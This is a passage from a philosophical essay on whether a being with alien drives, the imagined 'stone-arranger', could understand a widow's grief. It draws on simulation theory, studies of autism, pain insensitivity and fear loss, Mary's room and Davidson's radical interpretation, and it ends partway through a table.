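The stone-arranger has both problems with Ruth. Suppose someone has taken one stone from the grave. To predict what Ruth will do, the stone-arranger imagines having a row of stones with a gap in it. The gap would bother it, but any flat grey stone of the right size would fix that, so it predicts that Ruth will walk to the beach, choose a replacement and go home content. In fact she searches the churchyard for the old stone. When the stone-arranger tries again, pretending to care about the row ten times as much, it still wrongly predicts that she will go to the beach for a replacement, only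 faster.

It might then draw on the nearest thing it has to a bereavement. When a child kicks over one of its heaps, it is upset and rebuilds the heap. If it modelled Ruth's loss on this, it would expect her to start looking for another husband, and to feel better as soon as she had one.

The stone-arranger would correctly predict Ruth's search if it pretended to want that particular stone. But nothing in its own mind suggests doing this. Someone would have to tell it that Ruth's husband had picked the stone up on their last holiday, and that people become attached to such things. It could then predict the search by ordinary reasoning about what she wants, without using its own emotions.

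If the stone-arranger had a mind like his neighbours', he would also notice exceptions that nobody had told him about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the rule that Little Jimmy is happy every time he finds a dollar. People can apply this rule without simulating anything, but they also see at once that he might not be happy if the dollar was the one his sister had been crying over. Perhaps they see this by putting themselves in his place, in which case they are using simulation to judge when the rule applies. Without such a mind, the stone-arranger might learn that Ruth likes company on Sundays and then invite her to a party on the anniversary of the funeral.

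The stone-arranger could understand more of Ruth's grief on Heal's version of the theory than on Goldman's. Grief gives Ruth reasons for some of what she does. She visits the grave because her husband is buried there, and anyone who can reason from a desire to an action can understand why she goes once they know what she wants. Grief may also keep her awake and make her lose track of conversations. These effects are more like those of Frank's drug, and on Heal's account her neighbours need information about them too, though they may have it from their own bereavements.

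### Disgust felt and disgust recognised

There is good evidence that imagination reuses some of the systems involved in perception. People with left neglect do not perceive the left half of the space in front of them, and they also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. The best-known evidence for emotions concerns disgust. In 2003, Bruno Wicker and colleagues scanned the brains of people watching videos of disgusted faces and then inhaling foul smells. The left anterior insula, a region folded inside the cortex, responded especially strongly both times. Other researchers have reported similar overlaps for pain and touch.

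These overlaps don't show that people use their own disgust to recognise it in others. The insula might respond because the viewer has already recognised the expression. The same doubt applies to mirror neurons, which respond to actions. As of 2017, nobody had tested whether disrupting the mirror-neuron circuit in monkeys impaired their understanding of what others were doing, and the evidence from people with brain damage was inconclusive. Some researchers think mirroring happens after the observer has understood the action and helps her predict the next movement.

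People who have lost an emotion provide a better test. If recognising an emotion in a face depends on being able to feel it, people who lose the feeling should also become worse at recognising it. In 2005, Goldman and Chandra Sripada collected several cases of people with both deficits and argued that simulation was the best explanation.

The philosopher Luca Barlassina later examined Huntington's disease, which gradually damages the brain, including the system that seems to be involved both in feeling disgust and in seeing it in others. People with the disease have difficulty experiencing disgust and recognising it in faces. They still see well enough and know what disgust is, so neither poor eyesight nor forgetting explains the result. But they have no difficulty attributing disgust to someone when they have other visual clues, such as seeing that the person has just opened a bin full of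 rotting fish. Barlassina concluded that people recognise disgust partly by simulation and partly by using what they know about it.

This evidence supports the objection, but only for recognising emotions in faces. A stone-arranger with no grief of its own might be slow to see grief in Ruth's expression but still infer it from the grave, the date and the missing stone. Both conclusions are tentative. Brain disease seldom damages only one thing, so people might lose a feeling and the ability to recognise it together even if neither depended on the other. And people with Huntington's disease usually felt disgust normally for decades before they fell ill, so what they know about disgust may come partly from having felt it, whereas the stone-arranger has never felt grief.

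### Saxe's argument from error

Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, argues that people's mistakes about other minds are not the kind that simulation would produce. She starts with an example from physics, in which an inner tube slides down a spiral waterslide that ends a foot above the pool. When asked where the tube will land, many people draw a curved path from the end of the slide to the water, as if the tube would keep turning after it left. Someone who used a scale model might also make errors, but they would be scattered around the right answer. An error that nearly always goes in the same direction suggests that people are applying a mistaken theory.

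Ted Ruffman found an error of this kind in four-year-olds. A child and an adult sit in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. They both watch as someone moves a bead from the round dish into a bag, hiding its colour. The child knows that the bead is green, but the adult does not. When the experimenter asks what colour the adult thinks it is, most children say red, and none say yellow. A child who simulated the adult successfully would say that the adult didn't know, and one who let her own knowledge into the simulation would say green. Neither would say red, but a child would if she believed that people who don't know something always get it wrong.

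Adults also make one-sided errors. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how they thought their spouse would answer. They tended to take as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones. But they expected their spouse to claim more of the good and less of the bad, and students who had never met the couples expected this even more strongly. If the husbands and wives had used their own minds as models, they should have predicted answers about as fair as their own. Instead, they seem to have applied a common belief about how selfish people are.

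In other cases people expect too much of each other. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, many ordinary people were willing to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when an experimenter told them to. Saxe points out that such results would not surprise us if we could accurately simulate the people in the experiments.

Defenders of simulation usually say that the errors come from the inputs. Someone reading about Milgram's experiment at home has no experimenter standing over her, so her simulation may be sound but start from a poor description of the situation. Saxe accepts this explanation for the curse of knowledge, where people fail to set aside what they know, but not for the children's answers about the beads. A simulation theorist would have to explain why the children's inputs were wrong in just the way that produces "red", and why adults' inputs make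 spouses look too selfish and most people too rational.

Stich and Nichols were the first to use errors against simulation theory, but they later took a more moderate view. They suggested that people probably use simulation for the kinds of prediction they get right and theory for the kinds they get wrong. Saxe objects that people keep a rule of thumb only if it usually gives them the right answer, so an accurate prediction could come from either simulation or theory.

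Saxe's argument is convincing against a pure simulation theory of how people understand beliefs and decisions. It is much weaker against the idea that people understand emotions through low-level simulation, and she allows that the mirror system may help explain how people recognise disgust and fear. Still, if Ruth's neighbours use a theory to work out what she believes, the stone-arranger can learn a theory too, and it would be at a special disadvantage only in understanding her feelings.

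### Hybrids, and whether any mind must simulate

A simulation theorist can explain all of the errors Saxe describes by letting people's beliefs about minds influence the inputs to the simulation. Saxe grants this, but points out that the theory then loses its simplicity, since people would need a theory of mind just to set up the simulation. Many researchers have accepted this more complicated version. Suppose someone is trying to predict which of two election candidates an acquaintance will choose. When she imagines voting, she clearly prefers the first. Then she remembers things the acquaintance has said, how he dresses and what he does for entertainment, tries to imagine being like him, and chooses the second. She used her own decision-making to reach the prediction, but what she knew about him first changed the inputs.

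Researchers disagree about how much people rely on simulation and how much on a theory of how minds work. Nichols and Stich think people rely mostly on theory and use simulation as a supplement, whereas Goldman, Heal, Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft give simulation the larger role. Goldman says that mentalising is "often" based on simulation, but thinks it unreasonable to demand a figure yet. Currie and Ravenscroft more usefully suggest judging the importance of simulation by what people can no longer do when they lose it. By that standard, the evidence from Huntington's disease suggests that simulation is important for reading disgust from faces and much less important for inferring it from a situation.

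All of this evidence comes from humans, so it could show that people simulate without showing that a stone-arranger would have to. One of the main arguments for simulation is that a person who already has a decision-making system doesn't also need to store laws about how decisions work. That is a good reason to expect simulation in a species whose members live among their own kind. But a stone-arranger living among humans would gain little from simulating them, because its own decision-making system would keep giving it wrong predictions.

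Goldman and Heal's reply to Dennett also leaves open the possibility that the stone-arranger could predict other minds by using a theory. They said that a system very different from its target needs a theory to guide its simulation. Engineers use theories to predict what bridges will do, even though engineers are nothing like bridges.

Gordon makes a stronger claim, which would apply to any mind. He argues that to think of something as having a mind is to think of it as another "I", whose place one could take in imagination. On this view, a being that could not simulate at all could not think of anyone as having a mind. Even if he is right, such a being might still predict people well by using a theory of their internal states, without thinking of these states as belonging to an "I". The program that inferred a student's favourite food truck seems to do something like this. Gordon's argument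 also requires only that a being can put itself in someone's place, not that it does this well. The stone-arranger did put itself in Ruth's place when it predicted that she would go to the beach for another stone.

### The double empathy problem

If understanding depends on similarity, two people with unlike minds should misread each other. Autism provides a partial test. Psychologists have usually attributed misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people to a deficit in the autistic person. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, proposed that both sides contribute, and called this the double empathy problem. *The social self* quotes his definition of it as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". Milton held that the disjuncture becomes more marked the more differently the two people perceive the world.

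The test is only partial because autistic and non-autistic people have far more in common with each other than either group has with the stone-arranger. Autistic people can be afraid, grieve and love. We would learn little about a being with alien drives if the two groups understood each other perfectly. But if even this much difference caused misreading in both directions, the stone-arranger would seem less likely to understand people.

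Many people think they understand minds like their own better. Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson (2023), in *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, surveyed autistic and non-autistic adults, and both groups believed that they read their own group better than the other. But the married couples in Kruger and Gilovich's study also had confident beliefs about each other, so the survey answers are weak evidence of how well people read others.

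Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020) used a more direct method in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, based on the game of Telephone. A researcher told a story to the first person in a chain of eight, and each person retold it to the next. Some chains were entirely autistic, some were entirely non-autistic, and some alternated between autistic and non-autistic people. Details were lost at about the same rate in the autistic and non-autistic chains, but significantly faster in the mixed ones. People in mixed chains also reported less rapport with their partners. Milton's proposal predicted these results, and they are hard to explain by a deficit in autistic people, since the all-autistic chains did well.

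However, the study was small. It had 72 participants, 24 in each type of chain, according to *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, which analysed some of the same conversations. Each chain had eight people, so there were only three chains of each type, and one or two forgetful people near the start of a mixed chain could have made a large difference.

In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), Crompton, Foster and colleagues repeated the experiment with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. A journal accepted their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose an analysis that suited the results. They aimed for six people in each chain. The first person watched a video of a man telling a story and then retold it to the next person. The researchers scored each retelling out of 30 for the details that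 survived. Each chain also passed on a factual passage, in case autistic people were better with facts than with fiction. About two-thirds of the participants knew whether the others in their chain were autistic.

This time the mixed chains did no worse than the others. The results favoured a statistical model that ignored the type of chain over one that included it, by a factor of about 8 for the story and 125 for the factual passage. The autistic chains lost details of the story slightly faster than the non-autistic ones, which nobody had predicted, but there was no significant difference between them overall. These results mostly support the earlier finding that autistic people pass on information to each other about as well as non-autistic people do, but not the finding that more information is lost when it passes between the two groups.

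The result for rapport, which participants rated out of 500, also changed. People telling the passages in non-autistic chains rated rapport about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and about 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. Among listeners, the gaps were about 22 and 21 points, though the gap with autistic chains was not quite statistically significant. Ratings in the autistic and mixed chains hardly differed. If being alike produced rapport, the autistic chains should have had about as much as the non-autistic ones.

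*Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment* (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025) used the same method with a puzzle made of 24 wedges. Each person twisted it into the shape of a dog, then showed the next person how to do it. The study had 310 participants in 54 chains, 18 of each type, and the mixed chains again did no worse. This result adds less evidence than a new group of participants would, because these were almost certainly the same people as in the larger story experiment, given how closely the numbers, ages and sites match.

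Crompton and colleagues suggest several reasons why the early result did not hold. Their new participants were more varied, so differences in age, gender or ethnicity may have mattered more than whether two people were both autistic. They were also younger, and younger autistic people may put more effort into hiding their autistic traits. Finally, retelling a passage is simpler than having a real conversation.

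This last reason limits what we can learn about mentalising from either result. A listener can remember that a character in a story lost his hat without knowing what the storyteller thinks or feels. The 2025 experiment is a good reason to stop citing the 2020 one as evidence that unlike minds can't communicate, but it does not show that such minds read each other's feelings well.

*Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024) tested feelings more directly, though in one direction only. In the study, 81 adults from the general population watched short videos of two autistic and two non-autistic people describing emotional events in their lives. As they watched, they continually rated how strongly the speaker was feeling the emotion, and the researchers compared these ratings with the speaker's own. For happiness, the average correlation was 0.87 with non-autistic speakers and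 0.78 with autistic ones, and for sadness it was 0.91 and 0.86. There was no significant difference for anger or fear. Participants therefore followed the autistic speakers' happiness and sadness somewhat less well, but still closely. With only two speakers of each kind, the difference could also be due to one person who didn't show much on her face.

Cheang and colleagues also tested whether similarity helped by giving participants a questionnaire about autistic traits. They predicted that those with higher scores would do relatively better with the autistic speakers, but found no such advantage. The earlier studies they describe are also mixed. In one, non-autistic people were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic faces than of non-autistic ones, but autistic people were just as bad with the autistic faces. In another, autistic and non-autistic people animated triangles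 to show one character coaxing or mocking another. Non-autistic viewers understood the animations by non-autistic people better, while autistic viewers understood both equally well.

The clearest evidence that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other concerns movement. The two groups tend to move differently, and Crompton and colleagues cite studies in which each group predicted the actions of its own members more accurately. We would expect this result if people used their own motor systems to predict others' actions, as theories of low-level simulation suggest. However, predicting someone's next movement is very different from understanding an emotion such as grief.

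Even if the misreading runs in both directions, that would not be enough to establish simulation, because theory-theorists would expect it too. On their view, someone who learns a theory of mind from the people around her will learn one that fits those people best, so she should have trouble with unfamiliar minds. The triangle experiment may be an example. Autistic people spend much of their lives among non-autistic people and have to learn to understand them, while many non-autistic people get little practice understanding autistic people. To separate similarity from practice, researchers could test non-autistic people who have lived for years with an autistic husband, wife or child. If these relatives read autistic strangers as well as autistic people do, practice can make up for at least this much difference between minds.

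## The case that some feelings are understood only by those who have had them

Practice may teach people to read minds unlike their own. But suppose the stone-arranger practised until it could predict everything Ruth does. It would know when she was going to cry, how long she would stay at the grave and what would console her. The next objection is that it would still not understand her grief, because it would not know what grief is like.

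### Nagel's bat and Jackson's Mary

Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) is the usual starting point. Nagel held that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be it. Bats find their way by shrieking and listening for the echoes, and there is presumably something it is like to do this. A zoologist can learn how the echoes work and predict where the bat will turn. He can also imagine having webbed arms and catching insects in his mouth. But that tells him at most what it would be like for him to live as a bat does, whereas Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat.

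Nagel also suggested that intelligent Martians might be unable to form any idea of what it is like to be human, and that they would be wrong to conclude that it isn't like anything. The stone-arranger may be in the same position with Ruth's grief.

Frank Jackson's related example from 1982 describes Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts, though he later changed his mind. In 1986 he added that when Mary sees her first tomato, she also discovers how little she had known about other people's experience of tomatoes.

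The example works for emotions too. Suppose that Mary has seen colours all her life but has never been afraid, and that one day she is. The argument then goes:

1. Mary already knew everything that fear does, including what sets it off and what it makes people do.
2. When she was first afraid, she learned something about fear.
3. So there is more to know about fear than what it does.
4. So whenever she had judged that someone was afraid, her concept of that person's state was incomplete, even if her judgement was correct.

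The stone-arranger is worse off than Jackson's original Mary. Mary's eyes and brain can process colour, so she only needs to see a tomato to learn what red is like. The stone-arranger has no capacity for grief, so nothing that happened to it would show it what grief is like.

Alonso (2019), in *Understanding Other Conscious Minds*, tries to explain why a description of an experience leaves something out. On his account, a theory has to describe the experience in some kind of mental code, while a simulation copies it. He argues that people can copy some features of experience that are too difficult for them to describe in this code. The experience of seeing the Mona Lisa, for example, is from a particular angle, has very specific shapes and colours, and includes more detail than the viewer could hold in a single thought. The angle matters mainly for sight and hearing, but the other features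 could apply to grief. A neighbour who feels a little of Ruth's grief can attend to his own feeling and think, "She feels like this," but the stone-arranger has no such feeling to attend to.

However, Alonso's claim is only about human psychology. He allows that some other being might have a theory of mind so advanced that it could represent every feature of an experience without simulating it.

Nagel proposed something similar, an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences at least partly in terms that beings incapable of having them could understand. Telling a blind person that red is like the sound of a trumpet doesn't help much, but Nagel thought the structure of an experience might be easier to convey, though he expected any such description to leave something out. The stone-arranger could learn, for example, that grief comes in waves, that it can be worst on waking and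 that a smell can bring it on.

### What Mary learns

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains abilities, not information. Once she has seen red, she can imagine it, remember it and recognise it by sight. On this view, the stone-arranger could know every fact about Ruth's grief and still be unable to imagine it from the inside, just as someone could read everything about swimming and still be unable to swim. This inability might sometimes make Ruth harder to predict.

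The difficulty with this reply is that Mary seems to learn something that could be true or false. The first time she is afraid, she can wonder whether other people feel the same way when a dog runs at them. She might be right or wrong about this, but we don't usually call an ability right or wrong.

Brian Loar and others avoid this problem by arguing that Mary gains a new concept of something she already knew about. A chemist might know a great deal about acetylsalicylic acid without realising that it is the aspirin in her bathroom cupboard, because she has two concepts of one drug. Similarly, Mary used to think of fear as the state that makes people run from dogs, and she can now also think of it as the state that feels like this. Philosophers call the second a phenomenal concept. On this view, her earlier judgements about frightened people were true and were about the same state.

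I find this reply more convincing because it explains why Mary seems to learn something, but even if it is right, part of the objection still holds. If people normally get a phenomenal concept of grief by grieving, the stone-arranger does not have one, and its concept of Ruth's state is incomplete, even though it has not missed any further fact about her. Philosophers developed both replies mainly to defend physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and Ruth might not feel much better understood if the replies succeeded.

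### What "genuine" would have to mean

If genuinely understanding a feeling means having had it, the stone-arranger does not genuinely understand grief. But this definition also excludes many people whom we would normally say understand others well. Most of Ruth's neighbours have never lost a husband, so by this definition they do not genuinely understand her grief either. Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* quotes the pain researcher Marco Loggia, who asks how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how anyone can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail. A midwife who has never given birth may understand a woman in labour better than the woman's sister who has.

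Someone defending the objection could relax the definition to require only a similar feeling. David Hume thought that a man who had seen every shade of blue but one could imagine the missing shade from those on either side of it. A neighbour who has lost his mother might similarly imagine losing a wife. But the definition then has to say how similar the feeling must be. If a boy of twelve can understand Ruth a little because his cat died, it's not obvious why a being that has lost a heap it spent ten years building cannot.

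On a more practical view, understanding a feeling means knowing its causes, its effects and its importance to the person who has it. The stone-arranger would understand Ruth's grief if it knew that her husband's death caused it, that it keeps her from sleeping and that she would give up almost anything to have him back. A widow who assumed Ruth's grief was exactly like her own might understand it less well.

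This view is weakest on how much a feeling matters. Pain matters to people largely because of how it feels, so someone who has never felt it might not appreciate how much it matters. The stone-arranger could judge how much something matters to Ruth by what she would give up for it. If she refuses £500 for a beach stone, the stone matters to her a great deal. But the stone-arranger might still wonder why anyone would care so much about it.

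The philosopher Brittney Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, quotes a similar worry from the primatologist Frans de Waal, who thinks that without the emotional part of empathy we would be like Mr Spock in *Star Trek*, always wondering why people feel what they say they feel. Currie also discusses Olivia Bailey's idea of "humane understanding", in which we make sense of another person's emotion partly by feeling something ourselves. But on Heal's view, a being could also make sense of some of what Ruth does out of grief by reasoning from what she wants.

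The objection challenges the view that a being can understand minds without having human-like emotions. For it to defeat that view, "genuine" would have to refer to something that only the feeling could provide and that the being needed to understand the other person's situation. If "genuine" refers only to knowing what the feeling is like, defenders of the view can admit the exception and keep nearly everything else. The objection would be much more serious if a being that had never suffered in some way could not tell how badly others were suffering.

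### Empathy with chatbots

Recent papers on empathy and AI often don't settle this question, because they are about whether people can understand machines. Currie, for example, argues that people cannot empathise with ChatGPT, at least when it runs on GPT-4o, because it has no emotions, beliefs, values or interests, and so no point of view for anyone to take up. She leaves open the empirical question of whether chatbots can empathise with us.

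Schmetkamp (2020), in *Understanding A.I.*, thinks people can empathise with humanlike robots to a degree. She compares robots to characters in films. An audience can follow how a character sees her world even though a scriptwriter made her up, and Schmetkamp thinks we can ascribe a perspective to a robot in much the same way. Currie accepts that we can empathise with fictional characters, because we can imagine what they want, but she thinks ChatGPT doesn't want anything.

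Neither argument would show that a machine without feelings cannot understand people. Currie allows that ChatGPT might have something like a theory of our minds without having a mind itself. She also suggests that something that has never felt emotion might be unable to make sense of emotional concepts, which is close to the argument about Mary. The stone-arranger is an easier case for her than ChatGPT because it has beliefs and wants things.

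### People who have never felt pain

Some people have never felt physical pain because they have congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition in which the nerve fibres that carry pain signals do not work properly. In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) tested how well people with this condition judge the pain of others. They tested twelve people with the condition, according to The Neurocritic's blog post *Misery and Empathy* (2006). None of the twelve showed any discomfort when the researchers pricked them, pinched them hard or touched their skin with something at 50°C.

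The participants did three main tasks. They rated how much pain other people would feel in situations described in words, such as having a tooth drilled without painkillers or getting a mosquito bite. They judged pain from facial expressions. They also watched video clips of accidents, such as a skateboarder landing on his back and a gymnast falling from a bar, and rated the pain from 1 to 10. The clips did not show the injured person's face or include any cries.

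| What the patients judged | What they had to go on | Compared with people who feel pain |
|---|---|---|
| Situations described in words | What they had learned about pain | No difference |
| Faces | The expression | Very similar |
| Accidents on video | The accident alone | Lower and more variable ratings, with less distress at watching |

These results make sense if the patients learned about pain from other people. They have been told that drilling a tooth hurts, and they can learn what a face in pain looks like by seeing one. But when a woman falls forward on a treadmill and the camera doesn't show her face, the viewer has to work out from the fall how much it hurt. Most viewers can remember being hurt in a fall themselves, but any falls a patient remembers were painless.

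Danziger and colleagues compared the patients' ratings with other viewers' ratings, not with what the skateboarder or the gymnast felt. So the patients may have been right and the other viewers may have exaggerated. But people who have never been hurt by a fall have an obvious reason to underestimate how much one hurts, and the patients did not rate everything lower.

The patients also filled in a questionnaire about how readily they share other people's feelings, and scored about the same as the comparison group. Patients with higher scores saw more pain in both the faces and the accidents, but this was not true of the comparison group. Perhaps most people's own experience of pain gives them a rough idea of how much an injury hurts, however empathic they are, while the patients have to make more of an effort to judge it. But the study had only twelve patients, so two or three unusual people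 could have strongly affected this result.

In 2009, Nicolas Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned the brains of 13 patients who had never felt physical pain and 13 other people while they watched body parts being injured and faces in pain. Danziger told Science News that his team had expected a huge difference between the groups, but two regions associated with pain, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, responded in both. Other researchers had often taken this activity as a sign that viewers were mirroring the other person's pain with their own pain system. Because the patients had never felt such pain, Danziger's team suggested that the activity might reflect how upsetting the scenes were. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, points out that the same regions respond to the emotional pain of grief or social exclusion.

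This result also weakens one of Alonso's arguments. He thinks a simulation probably feels like the experience it copies, because the two use many of the same brain areas. If these areas can respond when someone who has never felt that kind of pain sees an injury, their activity does not show that the viewer has a copy of the injured person's feeling.

The groups did differ in some ways. Those who could feel pain became more physically aroused when the two regions were more active, but the patients did not. The more empathic patients had more activity in regions along the middle of the brain that help people take another's perspective. In the comparison group, activity there was only weakly related to empathy. Danziger said the patients' empathy was "far from automatic".

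Perspective-taking may therefore have replaced experience, but *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions another possibility, that growing up without pain might have changed how the patients' brains developed. The scans also could not measure the amygdala, which is important in processing emotion, because nearby bone interfered with the signal.

A bigger limitation is that the patients know what it is to suffer. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people with one genetic form of the condition who felt a full range of emotions, including painful ones. People with two other forms also feel emotional pain. Danziger's patients may therefore have understood a broken leg partly by thinking of a bereavement. The stone-arranger would have only something like a broken heap to compare with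 a bereavement, and that may be a much poorer comparison.

Researchers have also tried dulling pain in people who normally feel it. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports the effect in its title. But in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, researchers put a placebo gel on the right hands of 45 people, which made those hands less sensitive to pain. They had predicted that the participants would then have less empathy for pain in pictures of right hands than of left hands. They found no difference in the ratings or brain scans. The participants in both studies could remember past pain, so the experiments are weak evidence about someone who has never felt any.

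### A woman with almost no fear

A woman known as S.M. has a rare disease that destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain early in life. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, she could not identify fear in photographs of faces. She could draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted faces, but not a frightened one.

*(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?* describes how Justin Feinstein and colleagues tried to frighten the patient S.M. when she was 44. They showed her live snakes and spiders, took her round a haunted house and played her clips from horror films. She reported almost no fear, but said that most people would probably find the films frightening.

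S.M. has lost both the feeling of fear and the ability to see it in others, which seems to support the objection. But in 2005 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found a simpler explanation for her trouble with faces. She did not look at people's eyes, which give the clearest sign of fear. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised frightened faces as well as anyone else, though she still did not feel fear herself.

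Telling S.M. where to look helped her recognise fear, which suggests she had already learned what a frightened face looks like. This counts against the proposal that children need the amygdala to learn about negative emotions but adults don't need it to use what they have learned. Some researchers proposed this because people whose amygdala damage occurs later in life can usually recognise fear.

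Other evidence complicates her case. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* notes that half of the reported patients with amygdala damage recognise fear normally, and questions whether such patients are unable to feel it. In 2013, Feinstein and colleagues had S.M. and two other women with the same kind of damage breathe air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked. So S.M. can feel fear, though snakes and haunted houses do not frighten her. Testing how she judged other people's fear before and after her panic attack would have come close to testing what Mary learns when she leaves the room.

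### Having a feeling without being able to identify it

Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. A person with alexithymia might have a racing heart and a tight chest before an exam but not realise she is anxious. Theories that centre on introspection, such as Goldman's, predict that she would also have trouble understanding an anxious friend.

Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, cite many studies in which people with more alexithymia have less empathy, including less ability to understand what others feel. In their own study, 315 members of the public and 50 patients in a forensic hospital completed questionnaires. In both groups, alexithymia statistically explained some of the link between psychopathic traits and low empathy.

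This doesn't establish that people must understand themselves to understand others. The researchers gave the questionnaires only once, so they could not tell which problem came first. They also relied on people with poor insight into their feelings to describe those feelings. Their empathy score combined taking another's perspective, feeling concern and becoming absorbed in fiction, so someone who understood other people well might still score low because she felt little concern.

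Still, alexithymia suggests that experience doesn't guarantee understanding. A man with alexithymia may be lonely for years without recognising it, and fail to recognise loneliness in his brother. A stone-arranger that had learned about loneliness from other people might notice that the brother never has visitors and always finds a reason to keep the postman talking.

### What the stone-arranger would miss

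If the stone-arranger is like the patients who cannot feel pain, it will recognise Ruth's pain best when she cries or tells it what is wrong, and worst when she shows nothing and nobody has warned it that a situation might be painful. Suppose a letter arrives addressed to her husband, and she puts it in a drawer without a word. The stone-arranger might see only misdirected post. A neighbour who had been widowed would probably know at once why she didn't open it.

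Some of these mistakes are easy to correct. If the stone-arranger found that it always rated people's distress three points too low, it could add three points. But the patients' ratings of the accidents were more variable as well as lower, so the same correction would not work for every patient. Each would have to find out from injured people how far off his ratings were. The stone-arranger would also need people to tell it when it had underestimated their grief, and grieving people often keep their grief to themselves. It would have even more trouble with a baby or an animal, which could not tell it how they felt.

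No correction would teach the stone-arranger what grief is like. Even if its estimates became more accurate than the neighbours', it would still lack their phenomenal concept of grief. The neighbours can't be sure that their own grief was like Ruth's, but they can imagine how she might feel and ask her whether they are right. The stone-arranger could try this with the worst loss it has known, by telling her about the heap that took ten years to build, and she could tell it where the comparison goes wrong.

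## The case that wholly alien drives are unintelligible

On the objections so far, the stone-arranger has a mind but may not be able to learn much about Ruth's. A more radical objection is that a being with wholly alien drives would have no mind at all. If its drives had nothing in common with ours, we could never have grounds for saying that it wanted or believed anything, and a being without beliefs or desires can't understand anyone. The objection draws mainly on the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who asked how someone could interpret a speaker without knowing anything about the speaker's language or beliefs.

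### Davidson's interpreter

Suppose the stone-arranger had arrived in town speaking a language nobody knew. A shopkeeper notices that it says "pell" whenever it starts to rain, and guesses that "pell" means "it's raining". She is assuming that it has noticed the rain and is saying something it believes. If it were wrong about the weather as often as it was right, she could learn nothing about what "pell" means from when it said the word.

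Davidson (1974) points out in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means to him and what he believes. An interpreter starts out knowing neither, and needs each to find the other. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your companion admires "that handsome yawl". He may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently. You can work this out because you already assume a lot about him, such as that he can see the boat and is talking about it.

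An interpreter of an unknown language can't take the speaker's meanings for granted. Under Davidson's principle of charity, she starts by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, by her own standards, and then allows for errors she can explain. Davidson thinks she has no alternative, because she can't identify a mistake until she has matched most of the speaker's sentences with truths. A man who says that stones are good to eat might have one strange belief about stones. If he also says that stones are soft, bakers make them and they go stale in two days, he almost certainly means bread.

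Davidson's essay is mostly about belief, so the objection needs to extend charity to desire. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, quotes another paper in which Davidson hopes to find the speaker "a lover of the good" as well as a believer of truths. With that addition, the objection runs as follows:

1. A being has beliefs and desires only if someone with enough evidence could work out what they are.
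2. Nobody can work them out without first assuming that the being mostly believes what is true and mostly wants what is worth wanting.
3. The interpreter has to use her own view of what is true and what is worth wanting.
4. So a being has beliefs and desires only if it largely agrees with us about both.
5. A being with wholly alien drives does not agree with us about what is worth wanting.
6. So it has no beliefs or desires, and can't understand anyone.

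Many philosophers would reject the argument at the start, because some minds may be too strange for any human to interpret, just as some stars are too faint for any telescope to detect. Davidson considered a quick reply, that any evidence that we could not interpret an activity as language would also be evidence that it wasn't language. He thought this was true but needed an argument. His own argument was that a wholly alien set of concepts would have to be largely true but impossible to translate, and that we have no understanding of truth in a language apart from translating it. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes a similar step in his theory of belief, where he infers that beliefs must be largely coherent and rational from what an interpreter has to assume to attribute them.

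Moving from how we find out about minds to what minds can exist is a large step. Even if Davidson is justified in taking it, the argument does not easily rule out the stone-arranger.

### How much agreement interpretation needs

The stone-arranger agrees with Ruth about nearly everything. They both think that it is Sunday, the churchyard is on a hill, dropped stones fall, and there are fourteen stones on the grave. They disagree about whether the stones would be better in a heap. Davidson says that charity provides the background that makes disagreement possible. It cannot eliminate disagreement and isn't meant to. Ruth and the stone-arranger could not disagree about where the stones should go unless they agreed about which objects were the stones and where they were now.

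Davidson's argument therefore counts against total difference. It would exclude a creature that was wrong about everything around it, or that constantly contradicted itself and never acted to get anything it wanted, because we would have no reason to describe such a creature as wrong or as wanting things. But it doesn't exclude a strange goal in a being that perceives, remembers and reasons as we do. It would do so only if the principle of charity applied to desires separately, so that no amount of agreement in beliefs could make up for a disagreement in desires.

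Lewis's version of charity does treat desires separately. He imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how each particle in him moves, and trying to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. He proposes six constraints on a correct answer:

| Constraint | What it requires | Does the stone-arranger meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires roughly what we would have in his place | For beliefs, but not for its strongest desire |
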